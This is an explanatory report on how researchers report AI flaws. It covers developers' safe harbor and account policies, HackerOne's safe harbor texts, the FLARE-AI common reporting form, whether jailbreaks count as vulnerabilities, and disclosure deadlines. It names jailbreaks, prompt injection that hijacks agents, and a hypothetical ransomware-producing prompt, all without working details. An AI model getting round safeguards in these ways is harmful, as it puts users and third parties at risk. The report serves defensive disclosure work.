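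Those are sensible reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but poor reasons to leave the tester exposed to a lawsuit or a suspension. Companies often treat these as one decision, using a single list for what they will reward and what they will protect.

The table shows the position at five developers. For Google and Meta, the entries on good faith and accounts date from the 2024 comparison.

| Developer | Is safety research included? | Who judges good faith? | Are accounts protected? |
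|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly: a bounty for listed safety risks, which excludes jailbreaks | Not addressed in the bounty announcement | Not addressed in the bounty announcement |
| Anthropic | Reports are welcome, but model testing is outside the policy that contains the legal promise | Anthropic alone | No promise |
| Google | Partly: an AI bounty that excludes jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment problems | No legal safe harbor (2024) | No appeals process (2024) |
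| Meta | Partly: some AI flaws, if testers can reproduce them consistently | Meta alone (2024) | No appeals process (2024) |
| xAI | Reports are welcome at a separate address | No stated rule | No promise |

OpenAI opened its safety bounty in March (OpenAI, 2026). The program accepts attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, provided they work at least half the time. It also accepts ways of evading an account ban, so OpenAI is inviting conduct that would normally get people banned. The program excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programs on particular dangers, such as biological risks. OpenAI considers flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have a clear remedy, and the student's leak might qualify.

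OpenAI's announcement contains no promise about lawsuits or accounts. According to SecurityWeek, the safety bounty follows the same rules as the company's security bounty, with several additions. Before relying on those rules, a researcher should check whether they still contain the 2024 wording on academic safety research.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that welcomes reports without fully protecting the people who send them. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it will not take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the policy. It generally presumes good faith if they keep to its guidelines. But the policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", so this promise probably doesn't cover the tests that would reveal jailbreaks, even though Anthropic asks people to email it about them. The bug bounty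 rules Anthropic published in May 2026 have the same gap and the same clause on good faith. Anthropic doesn't promise in either document that testers will keep their accounts.

Joining a company's research program does not necessarily exempt researchers from its usage rules. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that Anthropic gave outside safety researchers free use of its models, typically worth $1,000. Anthropic's standard usage policies still applied to them.

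Google's separate AI bounty excludes jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment problems, though Google still encourages people to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Meta has rejected problems that testers cannot reproduce consistently, a difficult standard to meet when a system may answer the same prompt in different ways. But as of July 2025, Meta released the weights of its leading models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so researchers could run a model on their own computers and test it without an account that Meta could suspend.

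In its file for security researchers, valid until June 2026, xAI told finders that they took part in its bug bounty "at your own risk". The file capped the damages they could recover from the company at $200 and contained no promise not to sue them. The company now calls itself SpaceXSI. As of November 2026, its *Trust & Security* page invites reports through a public bounty but gives no assurance about lawsuits or accounts.

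### HackerOne's standard wording

Researchers would have less to interpret if companies adopted the same text. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other organizations, has offered a standard safe harbor for security research since 2022. It announced a separate one for AI research on January 20, 2026 (HackerOne, 2026).

HackerOne's two safe harbor statements differ mainly in what they cover. The 2022 *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* protects people who look for "a security flaw or vulnerability". The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* also protects people who look for an "unintended outcome", such as a biased, dangerous or wrong answer. Under either statement, the company treats the research as authorized and agrees not to sue or report the researcher. It also agrees to make the researcher's good faith known if someone else sues.

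The AI text is narrower in some ways. It covers only research that the finder reports to the company while the program is active, so it is unclear whether it protects someone who tests a chatbot and finds nothing worth reporting. If someone else sues the researcher, the company has to help only if the researcher asks and the company has the relevant information. The text also gives examples of conduct it may not protect, such as withholding findings until the company pays, or copying a system to build a competitor.

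Another limit is that the definition of good faith requires researchers to use their results mainly to promote the safety of the AI system or "those who use such AI system". Many of the people AI harms don't use it. The stranger whose address the student saw may never have opened a chatbot, and neither may a job applicant whom an employer's AI system rejects. A sensible reading would still cover research into such flaws, because fixing them would also make the system safer, but a hostile company could use the wording to argue otherwise.

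Neither text mentions account suspensions. A researcher could argue that a company cannot punish someone for breaking rules it has waived. The researcher might win an appeal on that basis, if the company had an appeals process, but an automated system could still flag the account.

In its guidance on both texts, HackerOne agrees with Longpre and colleagues that the company shouldn't be the sole judge of good faith. HackerOne also says that the company shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively after a disagreement, and that the two sides should look to established best practice if they can't agree. These principles are in the guidance rather than in the promise that companies adopt, and HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle a dispute.

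It is hard to tell which companies have adopted the AI text. HackerOne turns on the 2022 text by default for new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI text, and those that do get a badge on their program's page. HackerOne's announcement named several customers but no adopters, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* did not identify any adopters either.

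Anthropic is one of those customers. In the records of its older disclosure program, which closed in May (Anthropic, 2026), the 2022 safe harbor is listed as active and the field for the AI one is blank. Both fields are blank in the record of its current bounty. Anthropic may have adopted neither text for the new program, or it may be that nobody had filled in the fields. The older program also kept Anthropic's clause on "sole determination", which conflicts with HackerOne's guidance, so a researcher could not have known which would prevail.

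If voluntary adoption stays this patchy, the case for legislation gets stronger. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done so for AI safety research. A statute could set one standard for every developer and let courts decide disputes about good faith.

### Asking for permission

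A researcher whose test falls outside a company's promise can ask for permission. HackerOne and Anthropic both advise people to ask before doing anything the rules don't clearly allow. However, if the company doesn't reply, the researcher is no better off, and a written refusal may strengthen a later claim of unauthorized access.

In a 2017 study of ordinary software security, Alexander Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked a range of companies for explicit permission to assess the security of their products, and examined how the answers varied with the kind of researcher who asked. They also surveyed security researchers about their experience of legal threats.

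The same experiment could be run on AI developers. University laboratories and people with no affiliation could each ask for permission to try jailbreaks on a named model. The answers would show whether companies that publicly welcome reports would also authorize the testing, and whether they treat hobbyists differently from professors.

### Protecting accounts before or after a suspension

A legal promise is of limited use to a researcher whose account has been suspended. Longpre and colleagues describe two ways to protect accounts. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could examine suspensions.

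Under advance approval, the developer would give each partner organization its own keys to the system. The partner would decide which researchers could use them and would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already been this kind of intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. The group suggests starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government pilot program that already connects developers with researchers and nonprofits.

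This would stop the company's staff from choosing the researchers themselves. The group's members had a strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programs, and applicants without connections might never hear back. But the company could still choose only a few friendly partners, and a partner that had to answer for misuse might refuse the riskiest tests, which are often the most useful. People without an institution could also struggle to find a sponsor.

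Above all, advance approval does little for someone who finds a flaw by accident. The hypothetical student was using an ordinary account and had no research plan to submit. The system may also behave differently under special access than it does in the public product, so a test with an approved key could miss the flaw.

Reviewing suspensions afterward would help the student, but there are so many that it would take a lot of staff time. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. Most of these users were presumably not researchers, but if one in a thousand appealed by saying they were doing research, there would be 11,400 cases to review in six months, many from people who were lying.

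Longpre and colleagues therefore sketch a way to combine the two. Researchers would register their names, affiliations, topics and timetable with the company before starting. If the company flagged an account, it would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, whether the forbidden prompts matched the registered topic, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who might have 30 days to decide.

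Registration would make appeals much easier to sort, but it would favor people at recognized institutions, and unregistered researchers could have their accounts suspended without special review. This fits badly with the group's legal safe harbor, which protects people based on their conduct. An unregistered journalist or hobbyist who had done nothing wrong could be safe from a lawsuit and still lose their account.

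A fairer version would make registration optional. Registered researchers would get a quick decision, and everyone else could still appeal by providing a log of their prompts and the report they sent. A dated report is good evidence because a criminal has little reason to tell the company about a weakness. Companies can already easily recognize some testers. Anthropic's bounty rules, for example, require people to use a HackerOne email address for test accounts and to attach their HackerOne name to their requests.

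Thirty days is also a long time to lose access. While an appeal is pending, the company could restrict the account to harmless uses instead of closing it.

### The objection that safe harbors protect misuse

A company that has promised not to suspend researchers might hesitate to stop an impostor who claims to be testing its chatbot and keeps asking it for instructions for a weapon.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on how a person behaved, which someone can judge afterwards. Anyone who breaks the law, keeps a flaw secret or uses it against other people loses the protection, and the company can still look for misuse and act against it. On this view, the safe harbor doesn't help people with bad intentions, because their conduct would fail its conditions when examined.

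This answer is convincing for lawsuits. A company usually sues after the event, when it can look at the evidence, so it gives up little by promising not to sue honest researchers. The answer is less convincing for account closures, because a company closes an account to stop harm while it is happening. If the company later finds that the user acted in bad faith, it cannot take back dangerous instructions that the chatbot has already given.

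The remedy is to let companies suspend users quickly but require them to review the decision and correct mistakes. For the most dangerous topics, such as biological weapons, companies could reasonably require researchers to get approval in advance. The group concedes that its proposal needs to address counterarguments more fully and that the trade-offs need more empirical study. It would help if companies published how many suspended users claimed to be researchers and how many of those claims turned out to be true.

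### A hard case

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a chatbot write working ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The researcher reports it to the company, hears nothing and sends two reminders. After 90 days the researcher publishes the exact prompt, and within a week criminals are using it.

The 2024 clauses would probably protect this finder, who reported promptly and kept quiet for the usual period. But the clauses refer to a "pre-agreed" period, and a company that never replied could claim it had agreed to nothing. The policy should therefore state the number of days, counted from the day the finder sends the report.

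Anthropic's rules would lead to a different outcome, even if they covered jailbreaks. Researchers may not disclose a flaw until they receive written confirmation from the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, and it promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. But if it failed to reply, the restriction on publishing would have no end date.

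HackerOne's AI text sets no deadline, so the company and the finder would argue over whether the finder had acted in a way "designed to avoid any harm". The company could point out that a description of the flaw would have warned the public without giving criminals a working tool. The finder could reply that the company had ignored everything else the finder had tried.

The two ways of protecting accounts would also work differently here. A university that had approved the research in advance would be under pressure to withdraw the finder's access, because it would have to answer for the scandal. A reviewer looking at the case after a suspension would ask whether the finder had warned the company before publishing. Because the finder had done so, they should probably get the account back.

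The published prompt caused real harm, and a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the finder tested in good faith but published carelessly. Closing the finder's account would not help the victims, because the criminals already have the prompt and only a fix would stop it from working. A well-written promise would keep the finder's legal and account protection for the testing and the report whatever happened later, and set separate conditions for publication. If a company could cancel all protection over an unauthorized publication, it could ignore a report and then punish the finder for going public.

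## Choosing where to send a report

The student must now decide whom to tell about the leak. Each of the three companies can change its own chatbot. A coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center can alert other companies whose systems may have the same weakness, and public databases record AI failures so that others can learn from them. The student would probably do best to send the same report to all three companies and the coordinator on the same day, and to wait for a fix before telling any public database. This is difficult because the reporting channels are hard to find and differ in what they accept.

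### Twelve reporting systems compared

For the FLARE-AI study, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent reporting systems run by AI developers, security organizations and groups that catalog AI failures. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including nine people at AI companies and 14 academics. They used the results to design a common form.

| Reporting system | Problems accepted | Anonymous reports? | Route to publication? | Required fields | Total fields |
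|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI's content report form | Safety incidents | No | No | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | 4 | 7 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | No | No | 18–20 | 28–45 |
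| MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI | All incidents | No | No | 15 | 53 |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards | No | Yes | 6 | 13–19 |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty | All kinds | No | Yes | 9 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | All kinds | Yes | Yes | 7 | 19 |
| AIAAIC, a public list of AI incidents | All kinds | No | Yes | 9 | 10 |
| OECD reporting framework | All kinds | No | Yes | 7 | 29 |

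Some forms have a range because later questions depend on earlier answers. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, which matters to a finder who fears retaliation. Nine offer a way to make the flaw public. The OECD entry is a framework that some governments use internally, so the student could not file a report there.

The team looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and some have probably changed since. Anthropic, for example, closed its older disclosure program in May 2026. The comparison covers only forms and stated policies, so it can't show which organizations handle reports well.

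### Where reporting goes wrong

Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about the coordinators. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report. A button inside the chatbot is easier to find but may not help much with a serious flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe trying Google's button, which let them mark an answer as unsafe but gave them nowhere to explain the method that produced it. Both work in AI safety and have had to contact people they knew at the companies to get attention for their findings, which few doctoral students could do.

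A finder who locates a channel still has to work out whether it accepts the flaw. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google divides prompt-based attacks into four categories, and its bounty accepts three. SecurityWeek reported that the bounty excluded prompt injection altogether, so even careful readers can understand the rules differently. Organizations also categorize flaws and harms differently, so an answer on one form may not fit another.

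Most forms also lack fields for details that engineers need, such as the model version. Longer forms collect more details, but they take more effort to fill in and may discourage people from reporting. Among the experts, finders wanted short forms and recipients wanted thorough ones.

Reports also tend to stay with the company that receives them. According to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), a flaw in one general-purpose AI system often exists in similar ones. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for coordinating with other organizations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

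Confidentiality agreements can prevent a finder from warning other companies about a shared flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and participants must sign such an agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the terms don't clearly allow a participant to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, so a finder should settle this before signing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged for its members to share information about flaws, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to be told how much members use the arrangement.

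### Reporting illegal images

The last problem in the survey is the lack of guidance on reporting sexual images of children, which a finder cannot safely attach as evidence. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database had such guidance on its form. Google's bounty directs people to a separate form for illegal content.

FLARE-AI's form starts with a question about such material. If the finder answers yes, the form blocks the report and directs the finder to specialized authorities, including the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Child safety experts pointed out that people might file the problem under a broader heading, such as harm to children or human rights, so the team made the guidance appear for those categories too.

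The experts had recommended splitting the report in two. The finder would send the evidence to the authorities, following their instructions, and FLARE-AI would accept a second report that named the model and the risk but contained no images or prompts. This would be better than refusing the report entirely, because the developer needs to know that its model can produce the images. In the meantime, a finder could ask the hotline how to alert the developer safely.

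### Filling in the common form

The hypothetical student's report would begin with three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intent use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? The student would answer no to the first, because nobody seems to have misused the leaked addresses yet, yes to the second, because a stalker could, and no to the third. The form would then classify the leak as a vulnerability and hide questions that don't apply.

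The first question can be hard to answer. The study's sample report describes a test in which someone extracted part of an OpenAI model's internal weights, yet it classifies this as a real-world incident. By that standard, the student might reasonably answer yes, because a stranger has already lost some privacy.

Six fields are required:

| Required field | The student's answer |
|---|---|
| Reporter | An email address for questions, although contact details are optional |
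| AI system | The names of the three chatbots and their models |
| Type of flaw | Disclosure of private information |
| Description | One prompt makes each chatbot produce what looks like a real person's name, address and telephone number |
| Impact | Loss of privacy, with a risk of stalking |
| Timestamp | The date and time |

The student should leave the stranger's actual details out of the description, because several organizations will receive it.

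The full form has up to 30 fields. One asks which of the developer's policies the flaw might violate. The team originally labeled this field "policy violations" but added "potential" after experts warned that the label sounded as if the finder was admitting wrongdoing. The change is sensible because many finders have reason to worry about the terms of service.

### What engineers need to know

The six required answers are enough to submit a report but may not be enough for an engineer to reproduce the flaw. In ordinary software, a version number and a list of steps will often do. Machine-learning flaws are harder to pin down because data shapes the models, rather than a programmer's logic, as CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains. A useful report on an AI flaw should therefore also include:

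- **The exact model version.** "Claude", for example, covers several families of models, each with its own versions.
- **The access route.** The same model may behave differently on the company's website, through its API (the connection that programmers use) and inside another company's product.
- **The settings.** These include whether the model was in an extended thinking mode, whether it could search the web, and how much randomness the user allowed in its answers.
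- **How often the flaw appeared.** The report should give the number of attempts as well as the number of times the flaw occurred.

Developers told the FLARE-AI team that they also wanted a session identifier, which lets them find the conversation in their logs. This would especially help the student, because the company could see the leaked address without the student having to send it.

More attempts give a more precise estimate of how often a chatbot leaks personal data. Suppose the student tries the prompt 20 times on one chatbot, in a new conversation each time, and gets personal data three times. The leak rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. If the student got 30 leaks in 200 attempts, the interval would narrow to about 10% to 21%.

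If the true rate is 15%, an engineer who tries the prompt ten times has about a one in five chance of seeing no leak. Without the student's figures, the engineer could easily conclude that the report was wrong. But more attempts will expose more people's data, so the student should make only as many as are needed to estimate the rate.

Finders can meet this standard. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, participants in a large public test of an AI model prepared statistically valid reports of its flaws, and an independent panel settled disputes.

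### Reaching three companies and a coordinator

At the end of the form, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the student's answers. The student can download the report and choose which organizations should get it. The file is in a standard machine-readable format, so recipients can convert it for their own systems instead of asking the student to fill in another form.

The system saves the most time when a flaw affects many companies. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations by hand could take a day or more. But when they launched the system as a demo in July 2026, it could deliver reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. The student might still have to email the downloaded file to some of the three companies.

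Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how a FLARE-AI report can enter VINCE, the system the CERT Coordination Center already uses for software vulnerabilities. Specialists review the report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build products on their models. They can also give the flaw a CVE number and publish a notice. This could help a fourth company whose chatbot the student never tried. The student should still write to the three known companies directly, because the center may decide not to take the case.

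Each recipient should know who else has the report and when the student hopes to publish. Companies and coordinators told the FLARE-AI team that publication plans were critical for deciding which reports to handle first, but only the CERT and Google forms asked about them.

A regulator would need a separate report, because FLARE-AI does not prepare submissions for bodies such as the EU's AI Office. Some of FLARE-AI's recipients can forward reports to the authorities, however. A European student who wanted an official investigation could complain to a data protection authority.

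Another channel may open later, but mainly for organizations. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a confidential exchange called SAFE. Organizations would use it to report AI security incidents and near misses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* cites NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems as a precedent.

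### Unproven benefits and new risks

Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or helps companies fix them faster, and Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research. Their evidence so far comes from the consultation, in which security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. The team fixed the confusing terms and missing options that these sessions exposed, but the sessions didn't include a comparison between FLARE-AI and older forms. Most of the organizations consulted were in North America and Europe.

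Researchers could test FLARE-AI fairly by giving finders the same flaw and randomly assigning them to use either FLARE-AI or the existing forms. They could then compare how long the reports took, how many affected companies received them and how many engineers could reproduce the flaw.

In 2025, Stanford CRFM proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive reports and pass them on to everyone affected. A serious objection is the danger that attackers would target a central collection of unfixed flaws. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing reports centrally, but every recipient still has a copy that could leak. The student should therefore choose only recipients who can help fix the flaw, even if the form suggests more.

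Easier reporting also means more work for recipients. Security researchers warned that many reports with only slightly different prompts could flood the system. They suggested software that recognizes reports with the same meaning, since a search for exact copies would miss most of these duplicates.

### Whether to treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities

The student's leak is fairly easy to classify because exposing private data is a familiar security problem. Jailbreaks are more contentious. In a joint post of 2 September 2025, *From bugs to bypasses*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute examined how far the usual methods for handling software vulnerabilities could work for bypasses of AI safeguards.

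The two agencies cautiously supported bounty and disclosure programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They thought the programs could help keep safeguards effective after release and encourage responsible reporting. They advised companies to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that having a program doesn't automatically make a model safer. Rowe, summarizing the advice in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, notes that a company needs mature security practices first, or it may mishandle the reports.

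The main disagreement is over whether companies can fix jailbreaks the way they fix software. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and that disclosure programs are not the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. However, they also cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. If there are that many, blocking one reported prompt will achieve little unless the company also uses it to block similar ones. A report should therefore include the method as well as the prompt.

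A workable compromise is to treat only some bypasses as security vulnerabilities. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, applies security rules to reproducible flaws that are widely agreed to be undesirable, could soon help malicious people cause concrete harm, and have a feasible technical fix. These include universal jailbreaks and some bypasses related to cyberattacks or biological weapons. Transluce generally tells the developer about such flaws before telling the public, and may warn other developers whose systems could be affected.

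It takes a case-by-case approach to most other behavior, such as flattery, manipulation or hate speech. Secrecy may do little good if the developer can't fix the problem quickly, whereas publicity could help people choose a safer product. The same reasoning would apply if the student had found that chatbots gave worse legal advice to people with foreign-sounding names. Criminals would gain little from learning about the flaw, but customers would want to know.

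Transluce may also give no advance warning to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to protect researchers better, but users could suffer if the flaw is dangerous and the developer learns of it only when everyone else does.

The British agencies did not settle how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used. Anthropic has since published a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar scales for other dangers, because companies now grade most reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have an interest in making a successful attack look minor.

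The agencies also asked how open these programs should be, and two of Anthropic's programs differ on this. Its bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks requires an application and a confidentiality agreement, but anyone can report a jailbreak that gets its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. People who use the cyber program aren't paid, but they can tell other affected companies and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

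Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cyber program after the US government reportedly caused access to Fable 5 to be suspended. Another explanation is that a leaked recipe for a weapon could do exceptional harm. That would justify keeping the prompts and answers secret, but not limiting who can submit a report. A company could accept reports from anyone, restrict what the people who submit them publish, and let them warn governments and other affected developers in the meantime.

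## Getting the recipient to respond and fix the flaw

The student has sent the reports, and each company now has to confirm the leak, reduce it and agree on when the student may tell the public. Software vendors usually work to a deadline, after which the finder will publish whether or not a fix is ready. Scientific publishers face no such deadline and often leave well-documented problems unaddressed for years. Many AI developers run the same kind of reporting programs as software vendors, but there are very few figures on how quickly they respond.

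### The timeline and its deadlines

Coordinated disclosure has four main stages. First, someone at the company acknowledges that the report has arrived. Engineers then triage the report by reproducing the flaw, judging how serious it is and deciding who should deal with it. Next, they develop and release a fix. Finally, the finder, the vendor or a coordinator publishes details of the flaw.

A fix protects people only once it reaches them. When Willis (2025) announced a policy trial at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, he pointed out that one company's patch often has to pass through another company's product before users can install it. The same delay can happen with AI. A developer can change its own chatbot for every customer at once, but another company's product may still run on an older version of the model.

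Google Project Zero (2019) and the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* both set disclosure deadlines that apply even if the vendor has no patch.

| | Google Project Zero | CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 90 days after the report | 45 days after the report |
| Extra time | Up to 14 days, if the vendor commits to a fix within them | Negotiable, and longer if a fix means changing a technical standard |
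| Attackers already use the flaw | 7 days | Probably sooner, with no fixed number |
| Vendor fixes the flaw in time | Details follow 30 days after the fix | No fixed wait |
| Vendor refuses to fix it | Details become public, with the team's view of the refusal | The notice includes the vendor's statement, even if it disagrees |

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also publicly named the affected vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. CERT/CC normally counts its 45 days from its first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor cannot postpone the deadline by ignoring the message.

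### Why a deadline gives an outsider bargaining power

A company can put off a repair with few consequences if there is no deadline, because the finder can only keep asking. A disclosure deadline puts pressure on the company, which knows that its customers will hear about the flaw on a particular day and that it will look careless if it has done nothing by then.

For more than ten years, Project Zero's researchers let vendors choose the timing. Many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some of the flaws. A 90-day deadline produced much better results. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within the deadline and another 238 during a 14-day extension. Only 60 became public without a patch. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

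The team's own figures are the only evidence for this improvement, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons. Project Zero also says that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without deadlines, so other finders may have waited longer.

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lets outsiders follow individual cases. On 3 November 2026 it listed 57 reports from that year that vendors had closed. Half of them took 42 days or less, and three took more than 90. These figures make vendors look slightly faster than they were because they leave out reports that were still open. Six open reports had passed their deadline, and five of them concerned Google's own Android system and Pixel phones. Two of the Pixel reports dated from 17 March. A deadline doesn't guarantee a fix, even when the finder and the vendor belong to the same company, but the page makes the delay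 visible.

A fixed rule also works better than a threat the finder improvises, because the company can plan for the rule and has less reason to feel singled out. Project Zero had made only ten exceptions in 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws that took 216 days.

The student doesn't have Google's reputation or lawyers, but can still set a publication date. RCE Security's *Disclosure Policy* is a useful model from a small firm. The firm publishes after 14 days if the vendor hasn't acknowledged the report, and otherwise after 45 days at the latest. The student should put the date in the first email and never connect it with a request for money, because that could look like extortion.

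A coordinator can make the date more credible. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* tells finders they can ask the center for help if a vendor stops responding.

### Does disclosure speed up repairs?

The best-known study of this question is Arora, Krishnan and colleagues' *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined vulnerability records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a security information website, to examine how long vendors took to release patches. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a vendor will patch a flaw at a given moment if it hasn't already.

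Disclosure multiplied a vendor's chance of releasing a patch on any given day by nearly two and a half. For example, if that chance were 2%, the average wait for a patch would be 50 days. If disclosure raised it to 5%, the average wait would fall to 20 days.

Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors responded faster than others. Vendors took longer to patch flaws that CERT did not disclose. This somewhat supports involving a coordinator, although CERT may have taken on the flaws that vendors would have treated as urgent anyway.

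These flaws were not randomly assigned to be kept secret or made public, so the result depends on how well the model accounts for other differences between them. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a Shape of Code blog post that reanalyzed the data, shows how much these differences matter. In the raw figures, vendors patched privately reported flaws sooner than publicly disclosed ones, possibly because finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors deal with those first.

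After adjusting for severity and other factors, the post concluded that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a revised model. However, the post appears to misread its first model. In this type of model, a positive coefficient means a faster patch, and the average coefficient for private reports was positive, so the adjusted figures seem to favor private reporting too. The post also acknowledges that the first model fitted the data poorly.

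Arora and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they checked it against a second set of data. But the flaws they studied date from the early 2000s, and they measured the effect of disclosure, whereas a deadline is supposed to work before disclosure. Their study makes it plausible that a deadline would make an AI developer act faster, but it cannot show how much faster.

### What happens without deadlines

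Scientific journals set their own timetables for responding to complaints, and many articles that deserve a notice go without one. In 2023, José Luis Ortega and Lorena Delgado-Quirós studied 17,244 articles that had drawn comments on PubPeer, the site where many sleuths post their findings. They sorted the comments by type and looked for any notice from the journal. Only 21.5% of the articles that deserved a notice had received one, though the share was 34% for articles published in 2019. Some of the journals may never have received a direct complaint, so these figures partly reflect whether editors look for criticism as well as how they respond to it.

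Elisabeth Bik's work is a more direct test because she wrote to the journals. In 2016, Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang reported finding problematic duplicated images in 782 (3.8%) of the 20,621 biomedical papers they had checked. By Bik's account, journals still hadn't acted on most of the 782 about five years after she reported them. In November 2022 she wrote that all her reports had led to 956 corrections and 923 retractions, but that journals had not dealt with most of the papers she had reported.

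The journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology* did much better. Bik, Casadevall, Fang and two colleagues checked 960 of its papers and found duplicated images in 59. After investigating, the journal corrected 41 of those papers and retracted five, which means it acted on 78% of them. Each case took staff an average of six hours. When the journal started checking images before publication, resolving a problem took only about 30 minutes.

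Andrew Grey, Alison Avenell and Mark Bolland have also spent years following up their own complaints. With a colleague, they found implausible data in 33 clinical trials by the Japanese bone researcher Yoshihiro Sato. They took their concerns to the medical journal *JAMA* in 2013, but it did not retract the Sato trial it had published until 2016, and doctors could have relied on the trial in the meantime. In the opinion article *Correction of scientific literature* (2022), Besançon, Bik and colleagues argued that journals had dealt with serious concerns about COVID-19 papers too slowly for the corrections to do much good.

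The backlog is probably growing. In a 2025 study, Reese Richardson and colleagues at Northwestern University looked at papers that appeared to come from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. The number of suspected fakes was doubling every year and a half, while the number of retractions took more than three years to double. They estimated that publishers would eventually retract only about a quarter of the suspected papers.

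One recent case shows that even an easily checked error can go uncorrected. On 13 November 2025, the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published a paper criticizing PubPeer as open to "misuse". According to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025), five of the paper's 17 references did not appear to exist. One was a *Nature* article supposedly by Ivan Oransky, who cofounded Retraction Watch. Anyone could have confirmed the problem in minutes by searching for the titles.

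Within a week, the journal added a note promising to take appropriate action after an investigation. The editor in chief was also the paper's last author. Springer Nature publishes the journal on behalf of a university in Tehran, and it called the case "complex" because an outside party owned the journal. Almost a year later, the journal still hadn't updated the article, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026). By contrast, the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the scholar Sarah Richardson about an invented citation of her work, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026).

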